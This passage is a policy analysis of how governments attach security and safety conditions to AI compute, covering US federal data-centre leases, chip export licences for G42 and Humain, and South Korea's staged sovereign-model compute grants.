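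The offer contained no subsidy. Developers would own their buildings but pay market rent for the land, all the construction costs and the cost of the government's environmental reviews. The plan would save them time. Agencies had to give these projects priority, with the goal of issuing every construction permit by the end of 2025. The Energy Department had to find unused capacity on the electricity grid, share the details with the winning developers and work with grid companies on the upgrades the developers would need.

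Waiting for power is expensive for AI developers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a technology policy think tank, put the capital cost of a data centre at about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity costs about 5 per cent of that, or roughly $560 a year. If the chips sit idle for a year because the data centre has no grid connection, the developer loses as much as 20 years of electricity would cost.

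### What developers had to promise

A developer's application had to include plans for financing, construction, labour standards, AI training at the site and security measures. The two departments would judge applications on at least 16 criteria, including sound governance and safety and security measures. The winners would take on further duties in their leases.

One duty was to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. These would protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The Commerce Department would choose the standards, but IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts, found that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres. A developer applying in spring 2025 therefore could not have known exactly what it would have to build.

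The owner or operator of the data centre also had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The memorandum would "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of national security and other significant risks. The order did not require a model to pass any test or give the institute power to delay a release. It also covered only models that a developer built, ran, stored or worked on at the site, so a developer could have trained its most dangerous model elsewhere.

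Several other lease terms had little to do with safety. Developers had to obtain enough new clean electricity to match their consumption hour by hour, buy or plan to buy some American-made chips, and make spare computing power available to small companies. They also had to report their investors, exclude any that the departments considered a security risk, and offer their models to the government for national security work at market rates or better.

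The departments had to impose these terms only as far as they judged them lawful and in the interest of national security or the public. The order gave nobody a right to enforce it in court. It bound the agencies, but a later president could redirect them. A developer would owe nothing until it signed a lease.

### The planned timetable

| Deadline or target | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Departments identify sites |
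| 31 March 2025 | Departments invite applications, for no more than 30 days |
| 30 June 2025 | Departments announce winners and set out how they can apply for leases |
| End of 2025 | Agencies issue construction permits |
| 1 January 2026 | Developers start building |
| 31 December 2027 | Data centres run at full capacity |

Winning the competition only allowed a developer to apply for permits and a lease. Developers would therefore have received almost none of the benefit before signing, apart from some help with permits and grid connections. After a developer signed, the government could still have threatened to end the lease if the developer broke its terms, but this threat would have been less credible if the armed forces had come to rely on models running at the site.

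The weakness of the timetable was that all these dates fell after Biden had left office.

### The order that replaced it

President Donald Trump left the order in force for six months, then revoked it on 23 July 2025 in a single sentence of a new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, along with the power plants and factories that supply them.

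| Subject | Biden's order | Trump's order |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Defense and Energy Department sites | Defense, Energy and Interior Department sites |
| Money | A review of whether existing loan programmes could help | Possible loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Permits | Priority mainly for projects on federal sites | Faster reviews on federal and private land |
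| Electricity | New clean power, matched by the hour | Help for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants |
| Security of models | Technical standards in the lease | No requirement |
| Testing of models | A memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | No requirement |
| Government use of models | At market rates or better | No requirement |

The new order gives developers more benefits while requiring less of them. It also weakens the government's position as a landlord, because a developer can now get faster permits without leasing federal land. Agencies can still write security terms into their leases, but no agency has to ask a developer to test or secure its models. The order does make leases on military bases subject to "security and force protection considerations", but that phrase refers to protecting the base.

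### The Energy Department's sites since then

The Energy Department had started looking for developers before Biden's order was revoked. On 7 April 2025 it listed 16 possible sites and asked companies for their views, according to BIC Magazine's *Department of Energy announces plan for AI data center*. On 24 July it chose four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for the first competitions. The department's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), issued on 8 September, describes the Idaho competition as the first under Trump. Developers therefore could not apply to the department for a lease while Biden's order was in force.

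The competition at Idaho National Laboratory offered up to 100,000 acres. According to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, the Department of Energy wanted "secure, large-scale AI computing facilities". Mondaq's *DOE opportunity to lease INL land for AI data centers* says that projects had to be viable without direct government funding and that the department expected to choose a winner on 19 December 2025.

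The largest project is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio that was on the list of 16 but not among the first four. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, plans a 10-gigawatt data centre there. The Associated Press' *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026) reports that the power supply would include 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants and that Japan would provide $33.3 billion for them. The partners broke ground on 20 March 2026, according to the Department of Energy.

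In August OpenAI agreed to become the main tenant. Forster (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that the company will take most of the site. The lease is for 20 years, according to Law360's *2 Firms Guide Ohio Uranium Site Data Center Development*. Energy officials were still promoting the project in mid-October (Steffen, 2026, *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*).

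The department has also chosen developers for two other sites. At Paducah in Kentucky, it picked the investment firm Brookfield in July 2026 to build a 1.8-gigawatt data centre, due for completion in 2031. Brookfield was still discussing who would use it, according to WTOP's *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026). At Savannah River in South Carolina, the department's nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt centre (NNSA, 2026).

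The announcements for Paducah and Savannah River mention no duty to protect model weights or let the government test models. NNSA makes any lease subject to "safety and security evaluations", a normal precaution at a nuclear site. The leases could contain security terms that the announcements leave out. The department has publicised a different condition. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) presents the Paducah project as consistent with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a commitment that data centres will not raise other customers' electricity bills. Biden's order had also made developers pay for their own power. The government evidently still attaches conditions to its land, and the one it kept after the change of president protects voters from an increase they would notice in their monthly electricity bills.

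The Portsmouth deal also shows how a safety condition can fail to bind the developer. OpenAI rents from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), which holds the federal lease. If the department had required its own tenant to sign a testing memorandum, SB Energy would have signed it, but SB Energy does not control OpenAI's models. Biden's order could have had the same problem, because it let one company own a data centre and another run it, and it bound only parties with a government contract. A landlord that wants to bind the developer has to require its tenant to pass the duties on to anyone who trains or runs models there.

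### Special compute zones

IFP had proposed a more ambitious bargain in early 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. It wanted the government to create "special compute zones", where companies could quickly build clusters of at least five gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance new kinds of power plant. In return, AI developers and computing companies would commit to security strong enough to resist hackers working for a foreign state.

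The argument for the condition starts from the risk that a developer that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that do not, even though the public would bear much of the harm from a stolen model. IFP called this a market failure and argued that federal help could make strong security "a sensible commercial decision".

Suppose strong security costs a developer 100 and loses it another 200 in business to faster rivals, but saves it 80 in expected losses from theft. Investing would leave the developer 220 worse off, so it does not invest. If the government offers a place in a zone, worth 250, only to developers that invest, then investing leaves the developer 30 better off. If every developer gets the same 250 without conditions, investing again leaves a developer 220 worse off than not investing. The argument therefore works only if developers cannot get similar help elsewhere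 on easier terms.

IFP thought Biden's order did too little to speed up permits and relieve equipment shortages, wrongly excluded ordinary gas plants, and set security requirements that were too weak. It asked Trump to fix all three problems. Trump's order went a long way towards fixing the first two, but it removed the security requirements altogether.

### Evidence from other security rules

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the policy research organisation RAND, examines how other industries persuade companies to pay for security. It compares American rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the power grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors, and draws on a literature review and interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

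Mitch and colleagues found two basic approaches. Some schemes reward companies that opt in, for example by letting them compete for government contracts, and others penalise any company in an industry that fails to comply. Mitch and colleagues concluded that an opt-in scheme is less of a burden but covers only the companies that want the reward, and that strict requirements may put those companies off. They rated an opt-in scheme for AI developers as medium on both security and likely compliance, and a mandatory one as high on both. A federal lease is an opt-in scheme, so it probably has the same limits.

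These ratings are informed judgements. Mitch and colleagues spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers and had too little public data on security performance to tell which rules work best. They found clear examples of rules failing because nobody had the capacity to enforce them. For example, the number of investigators for health records fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. To enforce signed leases, the government would have needed enough staff to inspect the sites and test the models.

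RAND's 2026 report *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* estimated the cost of powering a one-gigawatt data centre at 31 candidate sites and tested the findings in a workshop with 14 people from government and industry. Almost none of the sites had enough generating capacity, and the energy infrastructure would cost about as much as the data centre. The report recommends formal guidelines for partnerships between agencies and developers, covering who is responsible for security. Agencies need such guidelines before they sign the remaining leases, because changing a signed lease requires the tenant's consent.

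### The cost of a slow signature

Holding back a concession protects the funder only if the offer lasts until the developer signs. A developer that expects a better offer soon has a reason to wait. Suppose a federal site is worth 500 to a developer and meeting the lease conditions costs 300, so signing now is worth 200. Waiting for the next government costs 100. If the new government drops the conditions, the developer gets 400, and if it keeps them, 100. Waiting is therefore the better choice if the developer thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the new government will drop the conditions.

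Developers could not apply until after the change of president in January 2025, so they did not have to decide whether to wait. Biden's timetable allowed 167 days from the order to the choice of winners, so he would have had to sign the order in early August 2024 to choose them by his last day in office. Even 167 days was optimistic. NNSA asked for proposals for Savannah River in September 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*, and took ten months to choose a company to negotiate with.

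A signed lease would have survived the revocation, because cancelling an instruction to agencies does not cancel their contracts. The law firm Pillsbury still warned developers that political transitions may test how durable such arrangements are. A new government could also have agreed with the developer to delete the safety terms, or chosen not to enforce them. A statute is harder to undo, but it can expire. Mitch and colleagues note that the law behind the chemical security rules expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.

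Dropping the safety duties did not get the data centres built on Biden's schedule. In April 2025 Trump's Energy Department had the same targets: to break ground by the end of that year and start operating by the end of 2027. Portsmouth broke ground almost three months late, and Paducah is due four years after the target. The duties might have caused further delay, but power supply and construction would have delayed these projects anyway.

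### Whether developers would have refused

Developers with private sites might have turned down Biden's terms even if he had issued them earlier, because the terms required them to pay full price for federal land and accept duties that a private landlord would not impose. If they had refused, the government would have gained no commitments, and the developers would have built the same data centres elsewhere.

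OpenAI's behaviour gives some reason to doubt this. On 7 May 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, it wrote to the Energy Department to express interest in federal sites. The letter did not commit OpenAI to anything, and the company may have expected the order to be revoked. But its decision to rent most of Portsmouth for 20 years suggests that a very large federal site can be more attractive than the private alternatives.

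The testing duty was also unlikely to put off the leading developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed voluntary testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Strong security and the clean power requirement would have cost them more. Portsmouth's power plan relies mainly on gas, so it would probably have failed the clean power requirement unless the plants captured nearly all their carbon emissions. OpenAI's lease therefore does not show that the company would have accepted Biden's whole package.

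A developer may refuse a lease that combines safety duties with unrelated demands, even if it would have accepted the safety duties alone. Suppose the federal site is worth 150 more to a developer than its best private site, security and testing cost it 100, and the energy and chip terms cost another 200. The developer would accept the safety duties alone but refuse the full package, which costs 300. If its best private site were as good as the federal one, it would refuse any costly duty, and the government could bind it only through rules that also apply to private land.

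## US chip licences for AI companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Companies in the Gulf have needed the US government's approval to get the most powerful American AI chips, because it controls their export. By contrast, a developer that dislikes the terms of a federal lease can build on private land. G42, a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, both build AI models and want very large numbers of these chips.

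### How a licence works as a compute grant

An exporter that needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS can limit the licence to a named buyer and a set number of chips, and can attach conditions. The buyer still pays the full price, so the concession is permission to buy. In bargaining, this works much like a compute grant, because the buyer gains computing power it could not otherwise get and officials can release it in batches.

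A buyer that breaks the conditions risks losing the next batch of chips. The US government cannot easily recover chips already in a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, so its leverage depends mainly on the shipments it has not yet approved.

### Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42

G42 used to work closely with Huawei, the Chinese maker of chips and telecoms equipment. According to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft invests US$1.5 billion in UAE's G42 in pivot from China*, G42 agreed with the US government to divest from China before Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in the company. ThePrint, citing the New York Times, reported that G42 would remove Chinese equipment from its operations and stop using Huawei's telecoms gear.

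An Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement accompanied the investment. Microsoft (2024) describes it as a binding agreement between the two companies, drawn up in close consultation with both governments, that requires them to comply with American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. Because the parties are companies, Microsoft would have to enforce the contract, though the US government could refuse licences. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, said the government was monitoring the rollout, according to Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei*.

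The order of events favoured the US government. G42 weakened its alternative to US suppliers by giving up Huawei 19 months before the government authorised the chips discussed below. Meanwhile, Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had built up more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration. G42 could rent computing power from Microsoft, but Microsoft kept control of the machines.

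### The May 2025 framework

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and the UAE announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus, with a first phase of one gigawatt. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest outside the United States. A draft agreement would have let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to two unnamed sources in Malay Mail (2025). One fifth would have gone to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the Emirates.

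In return, the Emirates promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology to China or other barred users. They also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", in the White House's words, quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. A full campus in Abu Dhabi would therefore require another five gigawatts of data centre capacity in the United States.

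The Emirates had also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual output of roughly $540 billion. The pledge included no specific projects, so officials had wide discretion to decide whether the Emirates were keeping it.

### Licences that waited for investment

Nearly five months later the agreement had stalled. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, insisted that the Emirates finalise their American investments before he approved the chips, according to *Nvidia’s U.A.E. chip deal stalls over U.S. investment demands and China concerns* (2025), investingLive's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Worries about China also contributed to the delay.

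By early October the department had issued the first licences of Trump's second term. According to NDTV, a US official said they came after the Emirates had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in America. The official declined to give the sum. The licences covered American companies' projects and included no chips for G42. Any further licences would depend partly on how the Emirati investment plans developed, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

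Microsoft disclosed in November that it had received licences in September for more than 60,000 chips. It called the safeguards attached to them "stringent", according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025). The US government had thus released the first chips to companies under its own jurisdiction and held back those that an Emirati company would own.

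### The November 2025 authorisations

On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. This was about a third of G42's annual share under the draft agreement, and less than a tenth of the 400,000 chips Humain expected to need over four years.

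Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about these requirements on the day of the announcement and would monitor compliance itself. The department did not spell out the requirements in its statement, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had to admit inspectors, protect its model weights or merely file reports.

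Saudi Arabia also promised to invest in America. The day before the approval, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the country's pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). The timing suggests a link, though no official has described the larger pledge as a condition of Humain's licence.

Chips were arriving in Saudi Arabia by February 2026, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. That month, G42 announced plans to build a system to track its American chips cryptographically and verify who was using them. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress the system could give American policymakers "total transparency". A company that hopes for more chips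 has good reason to make such an offer. But Helberg also described the system as voluntary, so G42's announcement was not a binding commitment.

### Licence-free purchases until April 2027

In July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for shipments to approved buyers in the Emirates. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. Other Emirati companies still need a licence, and the listed ones remain subject to restrictions on who may use the chips and for what.

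The American companies' approval has no end date, but G42 and Core42's approval expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply again. People quoted in the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* said Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners.

Export control specialists do not know what would qualify G42 as a US company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) leaves open whether registering in an American state would be enough or G42 would have to sell a majority stake. It reports three interpretations of the deadline: a way out if chips reach China, leverage in talks about investment, or a step towards an American government stake in G42.

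Humain received no such exemption. In October 2026 it announced plans with Nvidia to install about 27,000 chips, starting in the last quarter of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027 (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

### Security promises and investment promises

| Date | Chips | Required before release | Who checked | What the US could still withhold |
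|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | None for G42 | Withdrawal from China and the assurance agreement | Microsoft, with the White House monitoring | Any licence for G42 |
| May 2025 | None yet, 500,000 a year in the draft | Security rules and matching investment | Commerce Department | The whole quota |
| September and October 2025 | Over 60,000 for Microsoft, none for G42 | Investment plans and "stringent" safeguards | Commerce Department | All of G42's share |
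| November 2025 | Up to 35,000 each for G42 and Humain | Unpublished security and reporting requirements | BIS | Later batches |
| July 2026 | No limit for G42 and Core42 | A place on the approved list | BIS, which has an officer in the Emirates | Approval after 6 April 2027 |

The clearest evidence that the US withheld a licence until a condition was met concerns investment. Lutnick demanded investment, and an official said it came before the first approvals. The licences came with security conditions, and concerns about China slowed them, but no official has publicly identified a security measure that G42 had to complete in 2025 before its chips could ship. The government may have settled such measures in private.

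The American government also accepted fairly weak evidence of investment. In October 2025 it released chips in return for investment plans, and in July 2026 the Emirates only "reaffirmed" their promise to match American data centres, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The largest concession followed Emirati help in the American war against Iran, though neither set of promises covered such help. The rule cites that help, along with the country's progress in controlling its own exports.

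Protection of model weights received less attention than chip diversion. The Emirati ambassador had called the 2025 arrangement a "Gold Standard" for securing both models and chips. But according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), in November 2026 BIS removed a Biden-era export control on the weights of the most advanced models, which it had already said it would not enforce. Any American protection for weights held in the Gulf now depends mainly on the undisclosed licence conditions and private contracts. None of the published terms requires G42 or Humain to test its models for dangerous abilities.

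### How much leverage the batches preserved

Suppose, with invented figures, that each further batch of chips is worth 100 to a company, and that secretly selling computing time to a barred Chinese customer would earn it 60. The US government will stop all later batches if it discovers the sale. The company does better to obey if

chance of discovery × value of the remaining batches > 60

The chance of discovery has to exceed 60 per cent when one batch is left, but 12 per cent is enough when five are left. Holding back many batches can therefore make up for weak inspection, and inspection matters most when few are left.

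The authorisations of November 2025 left most of the planned chips still to be approved, so the United States kept a good deal of leverage. It gave up much of its leverage over G42 in July 2026, with a rule that replaced the cap on the number of chips with a time limit. G42 can buy as many chips as it can afford and Nvidia will supply before April 2027.

Electricity limits how many chips G42 can use. Humain's plan allows up to 84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 200 megawatts planned for the Abu Dhabi campus in 2026 would run about 64,000 chips. G42 could still stockpile more if it expected BIS to refuse to renew its licence.

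Chips also age, so the US government keeps some leverage even after delivery. If chips stay competitive for four years, a company with 35,000 must buy 8,750 replacements a year to keep its stock competitive. A developer that has received a large sum of cash has no comparable need to return to the funder.

BIS introduced a more direct form of control in November 2026 with a rule that requires data centres abroad to get permission before providing more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, even if they installed the chips earlier (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026). The bureau still cannot collect the chips, but it can treat their misuse as a separate violation.

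Rival suppliers limit this leverage less than one might expect. AMD is also American and faces the same controls, though Huawei is outside them. Microsoft and Nvidia argued during Biden's presidency that strict rules would push allies towards China. That argument applies more strongly to a country still choosing its equipment than to G42, which would have to reverse its withdrawal from Chinese hardware.

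The Emirates' leverage over the United States is a larger constraint. They invest in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Microsoft owns part of G42, and American military bases in the country have become more important since the Iran war began. OpenAI is also a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus, so cutting off the campus's chips would harm an American developer. Each new joint project makes a US threat to stop supplying chips less believable.

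If G42 became an American company, US courts would have direct authority over it and the government would depend less on withholding chips. But G42 sells foreign governments computing power that they can keep under their own jurisdiction, and Andrew Leber, a political scientist quoted by EnterpriseAM, thinks American ownership would "fatally compromise" this offer. G42 also has reason to worry that more demands will follow, which is the hold-up problem from the developer's side. It gave up Chinese equipment in 2024, had to wait in 2025 while its government settled investment plans, and now faces a demand to become American.

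### Too weak or too slow

Opponents of the sales argue that the United States could lose its lead in AI by shipping chips to the Emirates, and that chips or computing time could reach China. Some also doubt that the administration would enforce its conditions. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan is the Emirati national security adviser and controls G42. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to invest $500 million in a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, which the White House denies. In November 2026 senior members of both parties urged Congress to pass tighter chip controls, though Hancock notes that the executive branch decides on licences.

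Supporters of faster sales fear that America will lose influence and computing capacity if sales are delayed. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes a "compute marathon" with China in which the side with more computing power leads, and identifies the Gulf as the main place for America to expand. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, were frustrated by the wait for approvals in 2025. Amit Jain, who runs the video company Luma AI, told Semafor that the approvals had removed "the biggest uncertainty" about using Saudi data centres.

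The complaint about delay is strongest against the investment condition, because waiting for Emirati money did nothing to keep chips out of China. Waiting for working inspections would have been easier to defend. The Middle East Institute wants the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements so that Gulf buyers know what to build. Publishing them would also let the critics judge whether they are too weak.

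## South Korea's compute grants to AI developers, released in rounds

South Korea's science ministry has divided computing power among several competing developers, whereas the US government had few buyers to choose between when it released chips to the Gulf in batches. After each of its first two evaluations, the ministry stopped supporting at least one developer. In January 2026 it cut off a subsidiary of Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, for breaking the programme's condition on independence from foreign technology. Safety counted for only a small part of the evaluation score.

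### What the teams receive

The ministry launched the programme in June 2025 to develop Korean models that perform at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading ones, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). That August it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom (a mobile operator), LG AI Research, NC AI (the AI business of the games company NCsoft) and the startup Upstage.

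The law firm Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) lists what each team gets: AI chips, data the government buys for all the teams, money to build and process its own data, and the right to call itself a "K-AI" company. The teams use the chips but don't own them, so the ministry can reassign a team's chips when it leaves.

Teams are evaluated every six months, and those that fail lose their remaining support. The ministry originally planned to narrow the field to two teams by the end of 2026 and support them through 2027. A team that failed the first evaluation, five months after its selection, therefore lost the chance to receive chips for almost two more years.

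### The first evaluation

The ministry announced the first results on 15 January 2026. Digital Today gives the criteria and the best scores.

| Part | Points | What it measured | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National benchmark | 10 | Mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety | 9.2 (LG and SK Telecom) |
| Common global benchmarks | 20 | 13 tests, including reasoning and following instructions | 14.4 (LG) |
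| Individual global benchmarks | 10 | Five tests against the leading model each team aimed to match | 10.0 (LG and Upstage) |
| Expert panel | 35 | Strategy, technology, results and wider contribution | 31.6 (LG) |
| User panel | 25 | Practical usefulness and running costs | 25.0 (LG) |

Ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 professional users tried the models. LG came first with a total score of 90.2.

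The ministry had planned to drop one team but dropped two. It dropped NC AI for finishing outside the top four, although the team included ETRI, a government-funded research institute. Naver Cloud scored high enough to continue, but the ministry dropped it because its model did not count as independent.

### The dispute over independence

The programme's rules defined an independent model as one that a Korean team had taken through every stage from design to initial training, and excluded models made by adjusting a foreign one. Naver Cloud had trained its own language model but used video and audio encoders from an existing open model. These encoders convert images and sound into a form a language model can process. Teams could use outside encoders, but the ministry objected that Naver had kept the borrowed weights frozen instead of training them itself, according to a briefing transcribed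 in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026).

Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model. The ministry did not consider this explanation because the evaluation had already ended, and it pointed out that Naver had never asked about encoders beforehand. But it promised to make the standard more specific for the next round, with scores that depended on how much of the training a team had done. The original wording evidently left room for disagreement about individual components. A funder that wants to stop paying when a developer breaches a safety condition needs to specify in advance which models, and which parts of them, the condition covers.

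With two teams gone, the ministry then softened the sanction by opening one extra place and letting Naver Cloud and NC AI apply for it, with no penalty for their first results. The winner would receive the same chips and length of support as the other teams. If Naver had returned and won the place, it would have lost little more than time. But Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao, another large internet company, all said they were not considering applying, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). The place went to a startup, Motif Technologies.

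### The second evaluation

The ministry dropped Motif on 18 August 2026, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*. The ministry at first kept most of the scores private to protect the companies. It published them in full on 27 August, after Motif objected to the result and the other teams agreed to the release. The scores appear in Kim (2026), *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

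| Part | Points | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global benchmark | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| National benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Expert panel | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Professional users | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| General public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best result on the research firm Artificial Analysis's global benchmark and the worst on everything else. Motif argued that people may rate a model more highly when they know a famous company made it. The two user panels decided the outcome, since Motif would have tied with SK Telecom for first place if the panels had given it the same scores as LG.

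The ministry could answer that it had settled the criteria with the teams, published them before the evaluation and received no objections. It agreed to review Motif's complaint within 15 days, but in October the contest still had only the three surviving teams. *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획* (안, 2026) reported that the ministry would give those three more of Nvidia's B200 chips. The ministry now expects to choose the final two in February 2027.

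### Where safety came in

The criteria that the ministry announced never made safety a separate condition for reaching the next round. The Korea AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates AI risks, helped with the safety questions in the first national benchmark. But that benchmark was worth only 10 points out of 100, and those points also covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts and reliability.

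In the second evaluation, safety and "social safety" were two of eight areas in a national benchmark worth 15 points. The best and worst teams on that benchmark were 0.7 points apart. Even with the best benchmark score, Motif would have finished 2.5 points behind LG, so the safety questions did not decide who was eliminated. A team could offset a weak safety result with better mathematics, but no score could compensate for failing the independence rule.

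The institute's *AI Safety Assessment* page lists models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons among the risks that need national attention. The institute could in principle have tested each team's model for such abilities before the ministry released more chips, but it has worked mainly on models that are already available. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch* (2026) found that Korea had no procedure for checking a model before its release, although the institute had evaluated 42 released models. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reported that the government's first safety evaluation of a Korean model, in December 2025, covered one from Kakao, which was not among the five teams.

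South Korea also has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026. Its duties do not depend on whether a company receives government chips, and the announced criteria did not make a team's support conditional on meeting those duties.

The ministry could have made safety a condition of the grants by copying its independence rule. It would have had to set a minimum standard before the teams applied, ask experts to check whether each team met it, and drop any team that fell short, whatever its total score. The standard could have required each team to give the institute early access to its models, which is easier to verify than a model's safety.

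### Why the ministry could drop a large company

Suppose, using invented figures, that a team's share of the chips is worth 100 to the government if the team keeps a safety condition and 70 if it doesn't. If there is only one team, withheld chips sit idle and are worth nothing, so the government does better to keep supplying the team even after it breaks the condition, and the team knows this. If a second team keeps the condition and can use the same chips, they might be worth 90 with that team, slightly less than 100 because it already has some. The government then gains 20 by moving the chips, so the first team has reason to believe a threat to withhold them.

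Naver's departure freed chips for other teams and did not threaten the programme. In January, the ministry told reporters that if nobody suitable wanted the vacant place, it might divide the chips set aside for that place among the three remaining teams. Digital Today reported that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, defended eliminations by saying that resources were limited and had to be concentrated.

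Naver was also fairly easy to drop. It runs its own cloud business, so losing the grant did not endanger it. The condition it broke was central to a programme meant to reduce Korea's dependence on foreign AI, and the ministry could hardly have ignored the breach and still called the result a national model. A government might be less strict about a safety condition it had added to a programme with another purpose.

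Competition among recipients works best when only one developer breaks the rules. If every team finds the same condition too burdensome and ignores it, the government gains nothing by moving the chips to another team. The threat of losing chips also weakens as the field shrinks. Once the ministry has chosen its two finalists, dropping one would leave it dependent on the other.

### The cost of losing

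The teams spent a lot of their own money preparing for the evaluations. *논란 이어진 ‘국대 AI’ 판 바꾼다…탈락 기업의 낙인효과만 남을까* (조 and 민, 2026) describes a stigma on companies that lost, even those with good technology, and reports that share prices fell sharply. Developers that stay out of a contest may miss out on a grant, but those that enter and fail an evaluation can also lose customers and investors who see the failure as a sign of weak technology.

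The reputational damage of being eliminated may explain why the large companies turned down the second chance. Suppose that reaching the final is worth 300 units to a company, competing costs it 100, and it has an even chance of success. Its expected gain is 50. If failure would also do 120 units of damage to its reputation, it has an expected loss of 10 and stays out. A little-known startup, for which that damage would be only 20, still has an expected gain of 40. Using eliminations to enforce safety terms may therefore deter the best-known developers, whose commitments the funder most wants.

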